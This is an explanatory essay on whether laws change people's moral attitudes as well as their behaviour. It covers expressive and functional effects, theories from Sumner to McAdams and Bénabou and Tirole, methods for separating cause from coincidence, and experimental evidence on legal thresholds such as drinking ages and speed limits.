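# Whether laws change public moral attitudes

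## What does it mean for a law to change attitudes as well as behaviour?

The expressive function of a law is its effect as a statement about right, wrong or social standing, apart from the penalties and entitlements it carries. A ban on workplace discrimination, for example, exposes employers to damages and also publicly declares that the state considers such discrimination wrong. Lawyers, sociologists and psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether such declarations change people's convictions or only their conduct and their guesses about what others think. The answer matters to reformers deciding whether to win people over before legislating or to legislate and expect opinion to follow.

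Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, described this function as law's role in "making statements", as opposed to controlling behaviour directly. He was mainly interested in how legal statements might change social norms, but he argued that legislators should not enact a statement that produces bad consequences, however reasonable or noble it seems. The value of a legal statement therefore depends heavily on its results, and Sunstein acknowledged that this raises empirical questions throughout. His definition leaves open whether people's views of right and wrong also change, since a norm can shift while many of the people who follow it keep their private opinions.

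A functional effect, by contrast, comes from the penalties, entitlements and changed circumstances a law creates. Most laws have both functional and expressive effects, which are hard to separate, but marriage law nearly allows it. Suppose a country opens marriage to same-sex couples, and consider a man of sixty who has been married to a woman for thirty years. The new statute doesn't require or forbid him to do anything, and his taxes, pension and marriage stay the same. If the statute leads him to disapprove less of gay couples, no penalty or benefit of his own can explain the change, and the law's declaration about the standing of those couples is a plausible explanation.

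It is only a candidate, because the statute does change other people's circumstances. The man may attend a niece's wedding or live next door to two husbands. If the wedding softens his attitude, the law has affected him functionally, though indirectly. Nadler (2017) raises a more general difficulty: law permeates social life so thoroughly that people's norms and values are hard to separate from its demands, and a person's response to a legal rule depends on social influence and on commitments to particular groups. The distinction between expressive and functional effects is therefore best understood as one between causal paths. A single law can work through both, and both can contribute to the same change of mind.

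### Four outcomes that studies run together

"The law changed attitudes" can refer to a change in any of four things. Behaviour is what people do. A perceived norm is what a person believes most others do or approve of. A personal attitude is what a person approves of, condemns or feels towards a group. Moral concern is the weight a person gives to another being's interests for that being's own sake.

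A law can change a person's behaviour and his view of what others think without changing his own moral attitude. Suppose a town bans chaining dogs outdoors, with a £200 fine. One owner, who has chained his dog for years, takes the chain down because he does not want to pay, so his behaviour has changed. He then notices that the chains have gone from every other yard on the street, and reads that the council passed the ban almost unanimously. He concludes that most people in town think chaining is cruel, which he had never thought before, so his perceived norm has changed too. But when a friend asks him privately whether chaining a dog is wrong, he still says no. He also gives the dog's comfort no more weight than before, and on hot afternoons he shuts it in the shed, which the ban does not cover.

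A researcher who counted chains would conclude that this law had succeeded, and so would a pollster who asked residents whether people in the town disapprove of chaining. Researchers would have to ask the owner for his own view to find out that his personal attitude had not changed. Even then, a respondent who has learned that his opinion is now unpopular may stop admitting to it, so a shift in the perceived norm can be mistaken for a shift in personal attitudes.

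A person's attitude can also change without any change in moral concern. The owner might eventually condemn chaining because he thinks people should obey the law, or because chains make the street look rough, and still care nothing for the dog. Evidence of moral concern has to come from situations the law doesn't cover, such as the shed. The sixty-year-old husband, meanwhile, may change his attitude to gay couples without changing his behaviour, since the marriage statute never required him to do anything.

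### Sumner, Allport and the limits of legislation

William Graham Sumner, a Yale sociologist, made the classic argument that law cannot reshape a society's morality. In *Folkways* (1906) he argued that a society's customs and its mores, the customs it holds to be right, grow by a slow natural process that statutes cannot redirect. Later writers compressed this into the slogan that "stateways" cannot change "folkways". *An American Dilemma* (Myrdal, 1944), a study of race relations in the United States, quotes Sumner's view that the failed attempts to control the new order in the South by statute after the Civil War had proved only that "legislation cannot make mores". Sumner compared onlookers to spectators at a natural convulsion, and said the outcome, like a volcanic eruption, had no ethical element.

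Sumner is more guarded in the book than the slogan suggests. He wrote that legislation, "to be strong, must be consistent with the mores", but he allowed that slow and long-continued effort could modify the mores if each change was minute. He ruled out changes that were large, sudden or essential.

American experience seemed to support his view. Schmidt (2008), in *Freedom Comes Only from the Law*, a history of this debate, describes two episodes that sceptics relied on. The first was *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), in which the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on Louisiana's railways and called legislation "powerless to eradicate racial instincts". The second was Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol. Its supporters had won the supermajorities needed to amend the Constitution, but the ban began to lose support almost as soon as it took effect, and the country repealed it in 1933.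 As late as 1948, four in ten Americans in one poll agreed that passing laws cannot force people to change deep-rooted prejudices.

Prohibition is good evidence that a law can lose the public support that produced it. It is much weaker evidence that laws never change opinion, and the segregation statutes of the same era suggested that they can. In 1955 Will Maslow, a civil rights lawyer, found it ironic that the North had lost faith in statutes as a way to change society in the same years that Southern legislatures were passing segregation laws meant to keep prejudice alive. According to Schmidt, sceptics usually answered that those laws merely reflected what white Southerners already believed.

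Myrdal considered Sumner's position a restatement of the old laissez-faire doctrine of a natural order, in which a law that agrees with the natural order is useless and one that conflicts with it is ineffective. On this view, almost nothing could count as a success for legislation, because custom explains both why some laws fail and why others take hold. A given law may still have taken hold because custom was ready for it, but the only way to find out is to know where opinion was heading before the law was passed.

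In the 1940s and 1950s, a generation of American social scientists and lawyers argued, contrary to Sumner, that attitudes can follow actions. Robert MacIver, a sociologist at Columbia University, wanted governments to attack discrimination, which consists of acts, because he thought this more promising than directly attacking prejudice, which consists of beliefs. More optimistic reformers, as Schmidt recounts, expected the beliefs to change too once people had to stop discriminating.

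The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed the best-known mechanism in 1954, in a passage reproduced in Tufts University's *Intergroup contact*. He wrote that equal-status contact between majority and minority groups in pursuit of common goals may reduce prejudice. The effect is much greater, he added, when law, custom or local atmosphere supports the contact, and when the contact leads people to see their common interests and humanity.

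Allport's account answers Sumner, but more narrowly than admirers of legislation sometimes suppose. In that account, contact is the main cause of the change in attitudes, and law strengthens its effect. Working side by side is also a change in people's circumstances, so much of the mechanism is functional. Other reformers of the period made an expressive claim. Charles S. Johnson, the president of Fisk University, argued in 1946 that government action teaches by example and gives the example "the authority of the national will". Evidence that integrated workplaces reduce prejudice would support Allport's account but would neither support nor weaken Johnson's claim.

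### Can a law "express" anything?

Some philosophers of law doubt that claims like Johnson's are even clear. Adler (2000), in *Expressive Theories of Law*, asked whether law has meaning in the way that language does, or only in the way that dark clouds "mean" rain. He was criticising theories that say the meaning of an official act helps determine whether it is morally right. For example, the law professor Richard Pildes had defended a Supreme Court decision that went against a bizarrely shaped voting district. He argued that such a district can be wrong because of the message it conveys about race, even if it dilutes nobody's vote. Dan Kahan, another law professor, had argued that imprisonment clearly condemns a crime, whereas a fine may suggest that the offender can commit it as long as he pays. Adler concluded that these theories are unpersuasive.

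Even if Adler is right, the expressive function of law can still be studied, because his argument concerns what makes official acts right or wrong, and he kept that separate from the question of what those acts cause. He gave the example of a utilitarian who believes that officials should say whatever best satisfies people's preferences. She takes official statements very seriously but holds no expressive theory, because for her the statements matter only through their effects. *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, his reply to critics, separates four things that an "expressive theory of law" might be about, including the cultural impact of legal decisions. He confined his criticism to theories about linguistic meaning and said that he meant neither to challenge nor to endorse the rest.

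So the causal question survives. Dark clouds assert nothing, and people who see them still fetch their umbrellas. In the same way a woman who hears of a new statute may infer that her neighbours' views have shifted, or that the forbidden act does more harm than she had realised, whether or not a statute can strictly speaking assert anything. (The routes from such an inference to a change of moral view are a separate matter.)

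The objection does oblige researchers to find out what message people take from a law. If the law's effect depends on that message, knowing what legislators intended is not enough. As with Kahan's fine, a legislature may mean to condemn an act but attach a penalty that the public reads as a price. People who never hear about a law cannot take any message from it.

### Telling cause from coincidence

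If surveys find more approval of a group after a law in its favour than before, the law may have changed attitudes, or changing attitudes may have produced the law. The second possibility, called reverse causation, is always plausible in a democracy, because legislators tend to act when voters' views have begun to change. Some leading black lawyers between the world wars took this view of their own field. They accepted, in a phrase that Schmidt quotes, that "the causal arrow ran from social change to legal change". An increase in approval after a law may therefore be part of a change that started years earlier.

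Researchers commonly respond with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places where a law passed with the change over the same period in places where it did not. The figures below are invented.

| | Support before | Support after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that passed the law | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| State that did not | 48% | 55% | +7 points |
| Estimated effect of the law | | | +3 points |

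Support rose by 10 points in the first state after the law passed. It also rose by 7 points in the other state, which had no such law, presumably because of influences at work in both states, such as younger voters replacing older ones. Subtracting that background rise gives an estimated effect of (60 − 50) − (55 − 48) = 3 points, rather than the 10 points a before-and-after comparison in the first state would give. The states can start at different levels, here 2 points apart, because the method compares changes in support.

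This comparison depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which means that without the law, support in the first state would have risen by the same 7 points as in the second. Researchers can't verify this directly because they can't observe what would have happened without the law. They can check whether support followed similar trends in the two states in the years before the law. If it did, the assumption is more credible, though some other event could still have made the trends diverge when the law passed.

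Reverse causation is a problem here because the states that pass a law first may be those where opinion is already moving fastest. Suppose support for the group rose by 10 points in the first state after the law passed. If it would have risen by 9 points anyway, the law added only 1. If it would have risen by 12, the law reduced support by 2 points, yet a study that assumed parallel trends would show a gain. A court ruling that imposes the same rule on states whose voters had not asked for it gives some protection against this problem, since local opinion did not determine the timing.

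Expressive effects tend to push the estimate down, because news of a law can reach people in states where the law doesn't apply. If 2 of the second state's 7 points came from people hearing about the law next door, then the true background rise was 5 points, and the law's effect in the first state was 5 points instead of 3. The comparison therefore works best for functional effects, such as those of a fine, which stay where the law applies.

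## How could a law change what people think is right?

People who hear that a law has banned an act may think worse of it because they infer that their neighbours disapprove of it or that it is dangerous, or because they trust the legislature. People who live under the law might also change their minds because they have to act differently, or because they meet people whom the law has made more visible. Each of these processes can increase approval of the law, so researchers easily confuse them. But the explanations differ in which of the four outcomes should change, when, and in whom, so the same evidence can support one explanation and count against another.

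### What a law reveals about other people

In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, the law professor Richard McAdams (2000) described two ways a law might influence people apart from its sanctions. One, which he calls an attitudinal theory and developed in a separate article, treats statutes and court opinions as signals of what the public approves of. People want others' approval but know only roughly what others approve of. Legislators who hope to be re-elected have good reason to find out. When they ban something, a citizen can infer that disapproval is probably more common than she had thought, and she may stop doing it to keep her neighbours' good opinion.

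Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how large the inference should be. Suppose a resident has no idea whether most people in her town would approve of a ban on leaf blowers, so she puts the probability at 0.5. She thinks the council would pass the ban with probability 0.8 if most people approved and 0.4 if they did not. Then the council passes it, and her new estimate should be:

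(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67

Suppose there are 100 towns like hers, and a majority favours the ban in 50 of them. The ban passes in 40 of those 50 towns and in 20 of the other 50, so a majority favours it in 40 of the 60 towns with a ban. If her council had voted the ban down, she should have lowered her estimate to 0.25, because a majority favours the ban in only 10 of the 40 towns without one.

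Now suppose she believes that the council ignores residents and would pass the ban with probability 0.6 whatever they thought. The calculation becomes 0.3 / 0.6, and her estimate stays at 0.5. The ban is as legally binding as before, but she learns nothing from it about her neighbours.

In a laboratory experiment by Tyran and Feld (2006), participants could contribute to a common fund or free-ride on the contributions of others, under a penalty too mild to make free-riding unprofitable. The penalty had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose significantly when the participants had voted for it themselves. The more votes it received, the more people expected others to comply. *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) reviews this experiment and also cites British survey evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic. After the government introduced a lockdown, many more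 respondents believed that most other people approved of social distancing. People's reduced movement was associated with that change of belief, not with the weakly enforced rules themselves.

These results support the attitudinal theory as an account of perceived norms and behaviour. They don't show that people changed their own views of what is right, and the theory doesn't require them to. In a study of Saudi men that Bénabou and Tirole discuss, participants substantially underestimated how many men in their social network approved of wives working outside the home. When researchers corrected the mistake, more of the men let their own wives do so. No law was involved, and the men learned only about other men's opinions. A person who learns that a norm is different from what he thought needs some further reason to change his own attitude, such as a belief that the majority is usually right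 about moral questions.

Nadler has a different objection. She argues that people care about the approval of their own group and seldom about the approval of "most people". She cites research in Turkey, where the law requires seat belts. Believing that seat belts save lives did not predict whether people wore them, but believing that important people in their lives approved did. She also mentions American parents who refuse childhood vaccines, among them affluent, educated parents in Malibu and low-income parents in the rural Midwest. These parents seem largely unmoved by vaccination laws because their own circles approve of refusing.

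The leaf-blower calculation can explain why. A small group has so few votes that its views barely affect the probability that a legislature passes a vaccine mandate. The mandate should therefore hardly change a parent's estimate of what her friends think, just as a ban from the council that ignores residents reveals little about what residents think. So the attitudinal theory predicts weak effects wherever people take their standards from a minority. The theory would be harder to defend if laws changed conduct without changing people's estimates of what others approve, or if decrees from rulers who ignore opinion changed those estimates as much as popular statutes do.

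### What a law reveals about harm

A law can also convey information about the act itself. McAdams and the economist Dhammika Dharmapala argue that legislation may change behaviour by signalling how risky the behaviour is. They rely on the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each of 101 legislators has a 60% chance of judging a risk correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A citizen who knows nothing about the risk would then have good reason to adopt the legislature's opinion. In practice legislators follow their parties and copy one another, so the real probability must be much lower.

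A law can change personal attitudes by informing people about harm. A landlord who thought lead paint harmless might learn of a ban, conclude that the paint poisons children, and condemn other landlords who use it. His belief about the paint has changed, but he always thought it wrong to poison children and cares about them no more than before. If this is how laws change attitudes, they should not change how much people care about others, or the attitudes of anyone who already knew the facts. If a ban changed the moral views of toxicologists as much as those of landlords, information about harm could not be the explanation.

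People must also be willing to accept information from the government. According to Nadler, American proposals to tax sugary drinks were based on the assumption that people would learn from a tax that the drinks were bad for them, but most of the proposals met strong popular resistance, largely because people resented the state telling them what to drink. In 2016 Philadelphia became the first major American city to adopt such a tax. Its mayor avoided the word "obesity" and presented the tax as a way to fund pre-school places, libraries and parks, and the council extended it to diet drinks, which don't contain sugar. A tax presented this way can still raise prices and reduce purchases, but it gives people little reason to think worse of sugar.

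### Reputation in the Bénabou and Tirole model

Bénabou and Tirole put information about other people and information about harm into a single mathematical model, which allows for the effect of penalties too. Each person decides whether to do something that costs him effort or money but benefits others. In slightly simplified notation, he does it if:

v·k + y + μ(H − S) ≥ c

Here c is the burden of the act on him. His intrinsic motivation is v·k, where v is how much he cares about doing good and k is how strongly that care attaches to this act. For people who care about consequences, k rises with the benefit to others. The legal incentive y is a reward for doing the act or a penalty for not doing it. The last term is reputation. H is the average v of the people who do the act and S is the average v of those who don't, so H − S is how much better a person looks for doing it. μ is how much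 looking good matters.

In an invented example, a new dog owner would have to build a fence, at a cost of 10, to stop chaining his dog. His intrinsic motivation to do so is worth 3 to him, and his neighbours' opinion of him is worth another 2. The total of 5 is less than 10, so without a law he keeps the chain. The council then bans chaining. Avoiding the modest fine is worth 4 to him, which brings the total to 9, still not enough. But he reasons that the council would have set a much heavier fine if many people in town were inclined to chain their dogs. He concludes that most of his neighbours must care about dogs, and that a chain in his yard would make him look unusually callous. Their opinion is now worth 4 to him instead of 2, which raises the total to 11, so he builds the fence.

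The law has changed his beliefs about other people, and through them the value of a good reputation, but his own v is unchanged, so he cares about the dog as much as he did before. Bénabou and Tirole assume that v is fixed, and refer readers interested in changing preferences to a separate literature of evolutionary models. Their model can explain changes in behaviour and perceived norms. In the model, a person can also condemn an act more strongly once he learns how much harm it does, since the harm affects k. But the model cannot explain an increase in moral concern, because the law never changes v, which is the closest thing in the model to moral concern.

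The paper concludes from the dog owner's reasoning that a light penalty can encourage compliance when lawmakers know better than citizens how decently people generally behave. A light penalty suggests that nearly everyone already complies and only disreputable people do not, while a heavy one suggests widespread misconduct. If lawmakers instead know more than citizens about the harm, a heavy penalty helps, because it convinces people that the harm is large. Lawmakers have reason to shape the message in either way only if penalties are costly to apply; otherwise they could set them at whatever level produced the conduct they wanted.

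Another experiment that Bénabou and Tirole report, by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2013), supports the pessimistic reading of heavy penalties. Pairs of players decided how much effort to put into a joint task. Substantial sanctions raised effort when the experimenter imposed them on everyone. But when a well-meaning third party imposed them after watching an earlier round, players who had worked hard concluded that their partners had been shirking, and reduced their own effort. The attitudinal theory seems to imply the opposite, since a strict law should signal strong disapproval. Both can be right, because a perceived norm may concern what people approve of or what they do. A harsh new law against littering might well convince a visitor both that the residents hate litter and that they drop a lot of it.

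People may keep acting differently after a law is repealed without having permanently changed their moral views. From 1990 to 1993 Britain replaced its property-based local tax with a deeply unpopular poll tax. Bénabou and Tirole describe a study by Besley, Jensen and Persson (2023) of councils in England and Wales, where 97% compliance had been normal. Evasion rose to about 15% and was still above its old level in 2009, long after a property-based tax had returned. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, evasion carries less stigma once it is common. This could explain why compliance recovered slowly even after the original grievance had gone, without any permanent change in what people thought about paying.

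### Coordination without persuasion

In McAdams's other theory, a law can change behavior without changing what anyone approves of. In many situations people mainly want to do what others are doing, and they need a way to settle on the same thing. The simplest case is choosing which side of the road to drive on. If there were no convention, an announcement that everyone should drive on the right could create one, even with no penalty, because each driver would expect the others to follow it and would want to avoid a crash.

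The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. When he asked people in New Haven where they would try to meet someone in New York if they hadn't arranged a place, more than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. McAdams argued that a law can also make an option stand out, and he cited experiments in which a simple message did so. In one, two players had to pick the same option out of three without communicating. They succeeded 40% of the time on their own and 98% of the time when the experimenters suggested an option.

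Real disputes usually involve some conflict as well. Two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge both want to avoid a collision, but each would prefer the other to wait. *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) reports an experiment using a game of this kind, known as Hawk/Dove or Chicken. Messages that highlighted one outcome tended to produce it, even when an openly random mechanical process had selected the message. This is good evidence that coordination is a separate mechanism, since a randomly selected message carries no moral authority and no information about public opinion. A message from another participant had a significantly stronger effect than the random one only when the experimenters had chosen that participant on merit, so authority seems to have an additional effect.

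A "No Smoking" notice can work in the same way, according to Nadler's summary of McAdams. It makes non-smokers more confident that others will back them up if they object, and a smoker who foresees the objection puts the cigarette away, even if he thinks the rule absurd. The theory predicts a change in behaviour and in expectations about behaviour, and it would fail if a law had just as much effect on things people do alone, where they have nobody to coordinate with. McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, define law's focal effect in terms of "self-fulfilling expectations of the behavior the law demands", and acknowledge that it is extremely difficult to test in the field. The main support therefore comes from laboratory results, and McAdams called the early ones indirect because they were not about law.

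A law that coordinates behaviour can change which acts people consider wrong. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a Sunday in September 1967. A Swede who would have been appalled to see someone driving on the right before the switch would have been just as appalled to see someone driving on the left after it. Her attitude to the act reversed, but she believed throughout that endangering people was wrong. A survey with questions only about the act would show a reversal in moral attitudes, even though this principle had not changed.

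### Trust in the lawmaker

Some people may think an act is wrong because an institution they respect has declared it so. In that case, the law changes their attitudes directly, even if they learn nothing about public opinion or harm.

Most research on legal authority studies obedience rather than moral beliefs. Nadler reports a great deal of evidence that people regard authorities as legitimate when their procedures are fair, but less conclusive evidence that legitimacy by itself makes people comply. Perceived injustice in one case can also weaken compliance with other laws. In one study, people who thought the outcome of an abortion trial was highly unjust were more likely than others to steal a pen afterwards. *Democracy, Law, Compliance* (2017) rejects the search for one general explanation of obedience, and includes regard for democratic decision-making among people's many reasons for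 obeying. A citizen can obey a statute for that reason, because a fairly elected parliament passed it, and still consider it a mistake.

Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher who thinks law works mostly through coercion, has argued that there is no evidence that people willingly give up their best moral judgement to follow a law they consider mistaken. Nadler thinks he is probably right about strong convictions. A doctor who firmly believes in assisted dying, but refuses a patient's request because the law forbids it, is most likely afraid of the penalty. Nadler adds that such cases are unusual, because most law covers questions people have no firm opinion about, such as which licence a small business needs. On those questions, people often just want to know the correct thing to do.

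If that is right, authority should change weakly held opinions the most and do least to settle deep moral disagreements, where reformers would most like to use it. The effect should also be larger among people who trust the institution, and it should persist when they learn that the public disagrees. If a respected court and a despised one had equal effects, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

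Surveys alone can't show whether laws change moral attitudes, because people often don't know what the law is. Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith (2001), cited by Nadler, found that people tend to assume the law is what they think it should be. Someone who considers an act wrong may therefore guess that it is illegal. Beliefs about what is illegal would then correlate with beliefs about what is wrong, even if no law had ever changed anyone's mind.

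### Approving of what is already in force

Rationalisation means coming to approve of an arrangement because it is now in force. The idea is that people dislike feeling stuck with something bad. A woman who hopes to defeat a proposed ban on parking in her street has good reason to keep its faults in mind. Once the ban is in force and clearly permanent, thinking about its faults only makes her unhappy, and she may begin to notice that the street is quieter.

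The timing of a rise in approval can help distinguish rationalisation from the effect of learning what others think. Residents learn what their neighbours and representatives think when the council votes for a ban, or earlier if the result is predictable, so any effect of that information should begin then. They learn nothing new about public opinion on the morning the ban takes effect, perhaps six months later, so a sudden rise in approval that morning would suggest rationalisation. The psychologist Kristin Laurin has looked for such rises by surveying people just before and just after bans came into force. The explanation would look doubtful if approval had risen just as much before the start date, or if people came to approve as readily of a law they expected the next government to repeal.

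Rationalisation would change personal attitudes, but perhaps only narrowly. The woman may come to like the parking ban without thinking that people who park in other streets do anything wrong, or feeling any more moral concern about parking. Some people instead resent a law more when they cannot escape it, and the economist Brian Wheaton has modelled how a law can push attitudes away from what it endorses.

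### Conduct first, attitudes afterwards

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why attitudes might follow behaviour, as the reformers of the 1940s and 1950s hoped they would. One is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their beliefs, which they can relieve by changing those beliefs. Another is self-perception, in which people work out what they care about partly by observing what they do. For example, a man who has walked his dog every morning since the ban on chaining may conclude that he is fond of the dog.

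Both explanations imply that lawmakers may change fewer minds with a heavy penalty than with a light one. People who act under a heavy penalty can explain their behaviour by the penalty, so they have no need to revise their beliefs. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid students to tell the next participant that a very dull task was interesting. Students who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did, apparently because only the $20 was a good enough reason to lie. Legal penalties should work similarly, so a £200 fine may remove the chains from every yard in town yet change fewer minds than a £20 fine that gets most people to comply.

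Bénabou and Tirole's model yields part of the same prediction. They note that the reputation in the model can be a person's reputation with himself, so that he feels pride or shame at what his conduct reveals about his character. As a penalty rises and less caring people start to comply, compliance becomes weaker evidence of good character, and he can take less pride in it. The shame of refusing also grows, so the overall effect may go either way. In this version he learns about his own values rather than acquiring new ones, though an observer would find it hard to tell the difference.

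A simpler possibility is that a law makes people try something and they find they were wrong about it. An employer who expected a racially mixed workforce to quarrel may discover that it doesn't. A heavier penalty doesn't weaken this effect, because the employer only needs to have the experience.

In all these functional explanations, the penalty changes people's conduct, which then changes their attitudes. They predict changes in personal attitudes, and self-perception might even increase moral concern, for example if a man who comes to think of himself as kind to his dog then lets it out of a hot shed. But they apply only to people who had to act differently. The long-married man of sixty did not have to, so if his attitude to gay couples changed as much as that of registrars who began conducting their weddings, his own conduct could hardly be the reason.

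### Contact with people whom the law has made visible

A law can also change whom people meet, or what they know about the people they already meet. When a country allows same-sex couples to marry, some couples hold weddings, invite their relatives and mention their husbands or wives at work. A woman may learn that a colleague she has eaten lunch with for ten years is gay, and this may affect her more than news reports about the law. Allport's theory of contact applies to her case, although here the law has made it easier for someone she already knows to be open, rather than bringing strangers together.

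The contact explanation mainly predicts a change in personal attitudes. It also gives more reason than most of the other explanations to expect a change in moral concern, because the woman comes to know a particular person whose happiness matters to her. The effect should grow gradually as couples marry and be larger where more of them do. A sudden change in the week the statute passed, before any weddings, would need another explanation, as would an equally large change among people who know no gay couples.

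Researchers can't establish whether contact with gay people changes attitudes just by asking people whether they know anyone who is gay. A gay man is more likely to come out to friends he expects to be sympathetic, so people who report contact may have been more tolerant to begin with. Their tolerance may have led to the contact, rather than the reverse. Stronger evidence would be an improvement in attitudes among people whose contact didn't depend on their views, such as employees who were already sharing an office with a man when he married another man after the law changed.

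## Do people judge an act differently when they learn that it is illegal?

Researchers can study the expressive function of law directly by telling some people that an act is illegal, telling others that it is legal, and asking everyone how wrong it is. Participants don't pay a fine, change a habit or meet anyone new during the experiment, so functional effects cannot explain a difference in their answers. Reverse causation cannot explain it either, because the experimenter decides who is told what. Psychologists first tried this in the 1960s, with conflicting results.

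### The law against the opinion of peers

In 1961 Parliament decriminalised attempted suicide in England and Wales, and a few months later Nigel Walker and Michael Argyle surveyed people about it. Those who knew of the change did not seem to find attempted suicide any more morally acceptable, according to a review by Bilz and Nadler (2008) in *Law, Psychology & Morality*. Walker and Argyle (1964) then ran an experiment in which they described acts such as dropping litter, being drunk in public and carelessly injuring someone with a thrown brick, and told participants either that the act was a criminal offence or that it was not. This made no apparent difference to how wrong participants thought the acts were.

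In 1967 Walker and the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz reported a different result. Their participants twice judged acts such as public drunkenness, borrowing money to bet and failing to stop a suicide. Between the two judgements, the experimenters told one group that each act was "now legal" or "now illegal". They told another group that more than 80% of their peers strongly agreed, or strongly disagreed, that it was immoral. A control group reconsidered the acts without either kind of information. Participants who were told the law moved their judgements towards it, but those who were told their peers' opinion moved further towards that opinion.

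McAdams's attitudinal theory would predict that people respond more strongly to peer opinion than to the law, because it holds that they treat a law as a clue to what others approve of. But participants would also respond this way if they respected the law for its own sake and cared more about their peers. To separate these explanations, the experimenters would have had to tell some participants about both the law and peer opinion.

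Bilz and Nadler doubt that much can be concluded from either study. Walker and Argyle used small samples and did little to make the law vivid, so they could easily have missed an effect. Berkowitz and Walker's participants answered a question, heard from the experimenter that the act was now illegal, and answered the question again. Some may have changed their answers because they could tell what the experimenter expected.

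### Just inside and just outside the law

In *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) studied real laws with about 7,000 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and China. They chose laws that set a threshold on a continuous scale, such as a speed limit or a minimum drinking age. The British figures below come from the 2021 version of the paper.

In one of the researchers' stories, a shopkeeper who knows that the legal age is 18 sells alcohol to a young man known locally as a vandal. Some participants read that the customer was 17 years and 11 months old, and others that he was 18 years and 1 month old. Each participant saw only one version, among 14 other stories, most of which had nothing to do with legal limits. Participants then rated the sale on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" (scored as −1) to "very socially appropriate" (scored as +1).

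The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the participants and paid them £30 if their rating of one story matched the most common rating. A participant who thought the sale harmless but expected most people to condemn it was therefore more likely to be paid if she called it inappropriate. Her answer showed what she thought the norm was, rather than her own attitude. But participants could also have tried to match each other by calling every illegal act inappropriate, whatever they thought the norm was. So in another sample the researchers asked 342 people for their own opinions, without a bonus, and paid 334 others for guessing the most common opinion in the first group. The results were very similar.

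Lane and colleagues used legal limits to rule out reverse causation. Parliament may well have chosen a drinking age of about 18 because people already disapproved of younger teenagers drinking. But that disapproval can't explain a sudden fall in approval between a customer aged 18 years and 1 month and one aged 17 years and 11 months, since maturity and the effect of alcohol hardly change in two months. Without a law, approval should decline gradually across this range, so a sharp drop at exactly 18 must be due to the law.

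It did drop sharply. The ranges below cover the different British samples and ways of asking.

| Act | Just legal | Just illegal | Fall in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult having sex with a younger person | 16 years 1 month | 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Selling alcohol to a youth | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Bringing in undeclared cash | €9,900 | €10,100 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
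| Driving after drinking | 0.079% blood alcohol | 0.081% blood alcohol | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Driving on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

Neighbouring answers on the scale are two-thirds of a point apart, so a fall of one point equals one and a half answers. In the stories about sex, alcohol and cash, an extra month or an extra €100 made almost no difference to people's judgments unless it crossed the legal limit.

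The driving laws had less effect. Ratings of drivers fell steadily as speed or blood alcohol rose, so part of the fall in the table would have happened without a law. To allow for this, Lane and colleagues fitted a separate line to the ratings on each side of the legal limit and measured the gap between the two lines at that point. Among students, the gap was not statistically significant for speeding and was borderline for drink-driving. In the general population it was about 0.5 for both, roughly half the gap for the other laws. Participants considered driving offences harder for the police to measure and easier to commit by accident, and those who thought so tended to respond less to the legal limits.

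Any prominent number might produce a jump, so the researchers told another 1,554 people about unofficial limits as well. The speeding story, for instance, mentioned a petition in which driving was described as appropriate up to 75 mph but not faster. In seven of ten tests there was no significant jump at the unofficial limit. In the drink-driving story, though, a limit proposed by a panel of scientists had about as much effect as the legal one under one of the two payment methods. People may therefore respond to expert advice on drink-driving about as much as they respond to law.

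The answers most relevant to moral attitudes come from the 342 people who gave their own opinions. Their approval also fell sharply at the legal limits, so the effect was not confined to perceived norms. For undeclared cash, approval fell by 0.86, compared with 0.97 among people paid to guess what others thought.

The size of a jump in approval at a legal age limit does not show whether the law changed attitudes below the limit, above it, or both. Suppose that without any law, people would rate selling alcohol to someone aged about 18 at 0. A drinking age of 18 could lower the rating just below 18 to −1 and leave the rating just above 18 at 0, or it could lower the first to −0.5 and raise the second to +0.5. The jump is 1 in both cases, but in the second case the law has made people more accepting of selling alcohol to 18-year-olds as well as less accepting of selling it to 17-year-olds.

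Participants may also have been condemning the lawbreaking rather than the sale, since the shopkeeper knew the limit and ignored it. In a further experiment with 2,767 people, Lane and colleagues asked how likely the person in the story was to keep a promise, return excess change or volunteer for a charity. These estimates also fell at the legal limits. They suggest that someone who will risk a conviction to make a sale probably cares less about other people than someone who will sell only when it is legal. If participants reasoned this way, a woman who condemns a shopkeeper in Leeds for selling beer to a 17-year-old might not object to a shopkeeper in Munich doing the same, because German law allows it from 16. The British law would have affected her opinion of people who break it, but not of teenage drinking.

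### Does it matter who breaks the law?

*Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023) used the same method with about 4,000 people in Texas and Florida to test whether a law attaches the same stigma to everyone who breaks it. There were theoretical reasons to expect a difference. For example, if courts often convict innocent members of one group, its members have less to gain by obeying the law, so breaking it is weaker evidence of bad character.

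The researchers varied the gender of a person in each story in Texas and the person's race in Florida. Only one of 12 comparisons showed a difference. A black father who bought a gun for a son just under the legal age was rated 0.37 lower than one whose son was just over it. For a white father, the drop was 0.08, which was not statistically significant. Since one such result in 12 could easily be chance, the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons in Florida, and the difference then narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiments were large enough to detect moderate differences between groups but could have missed small ones.

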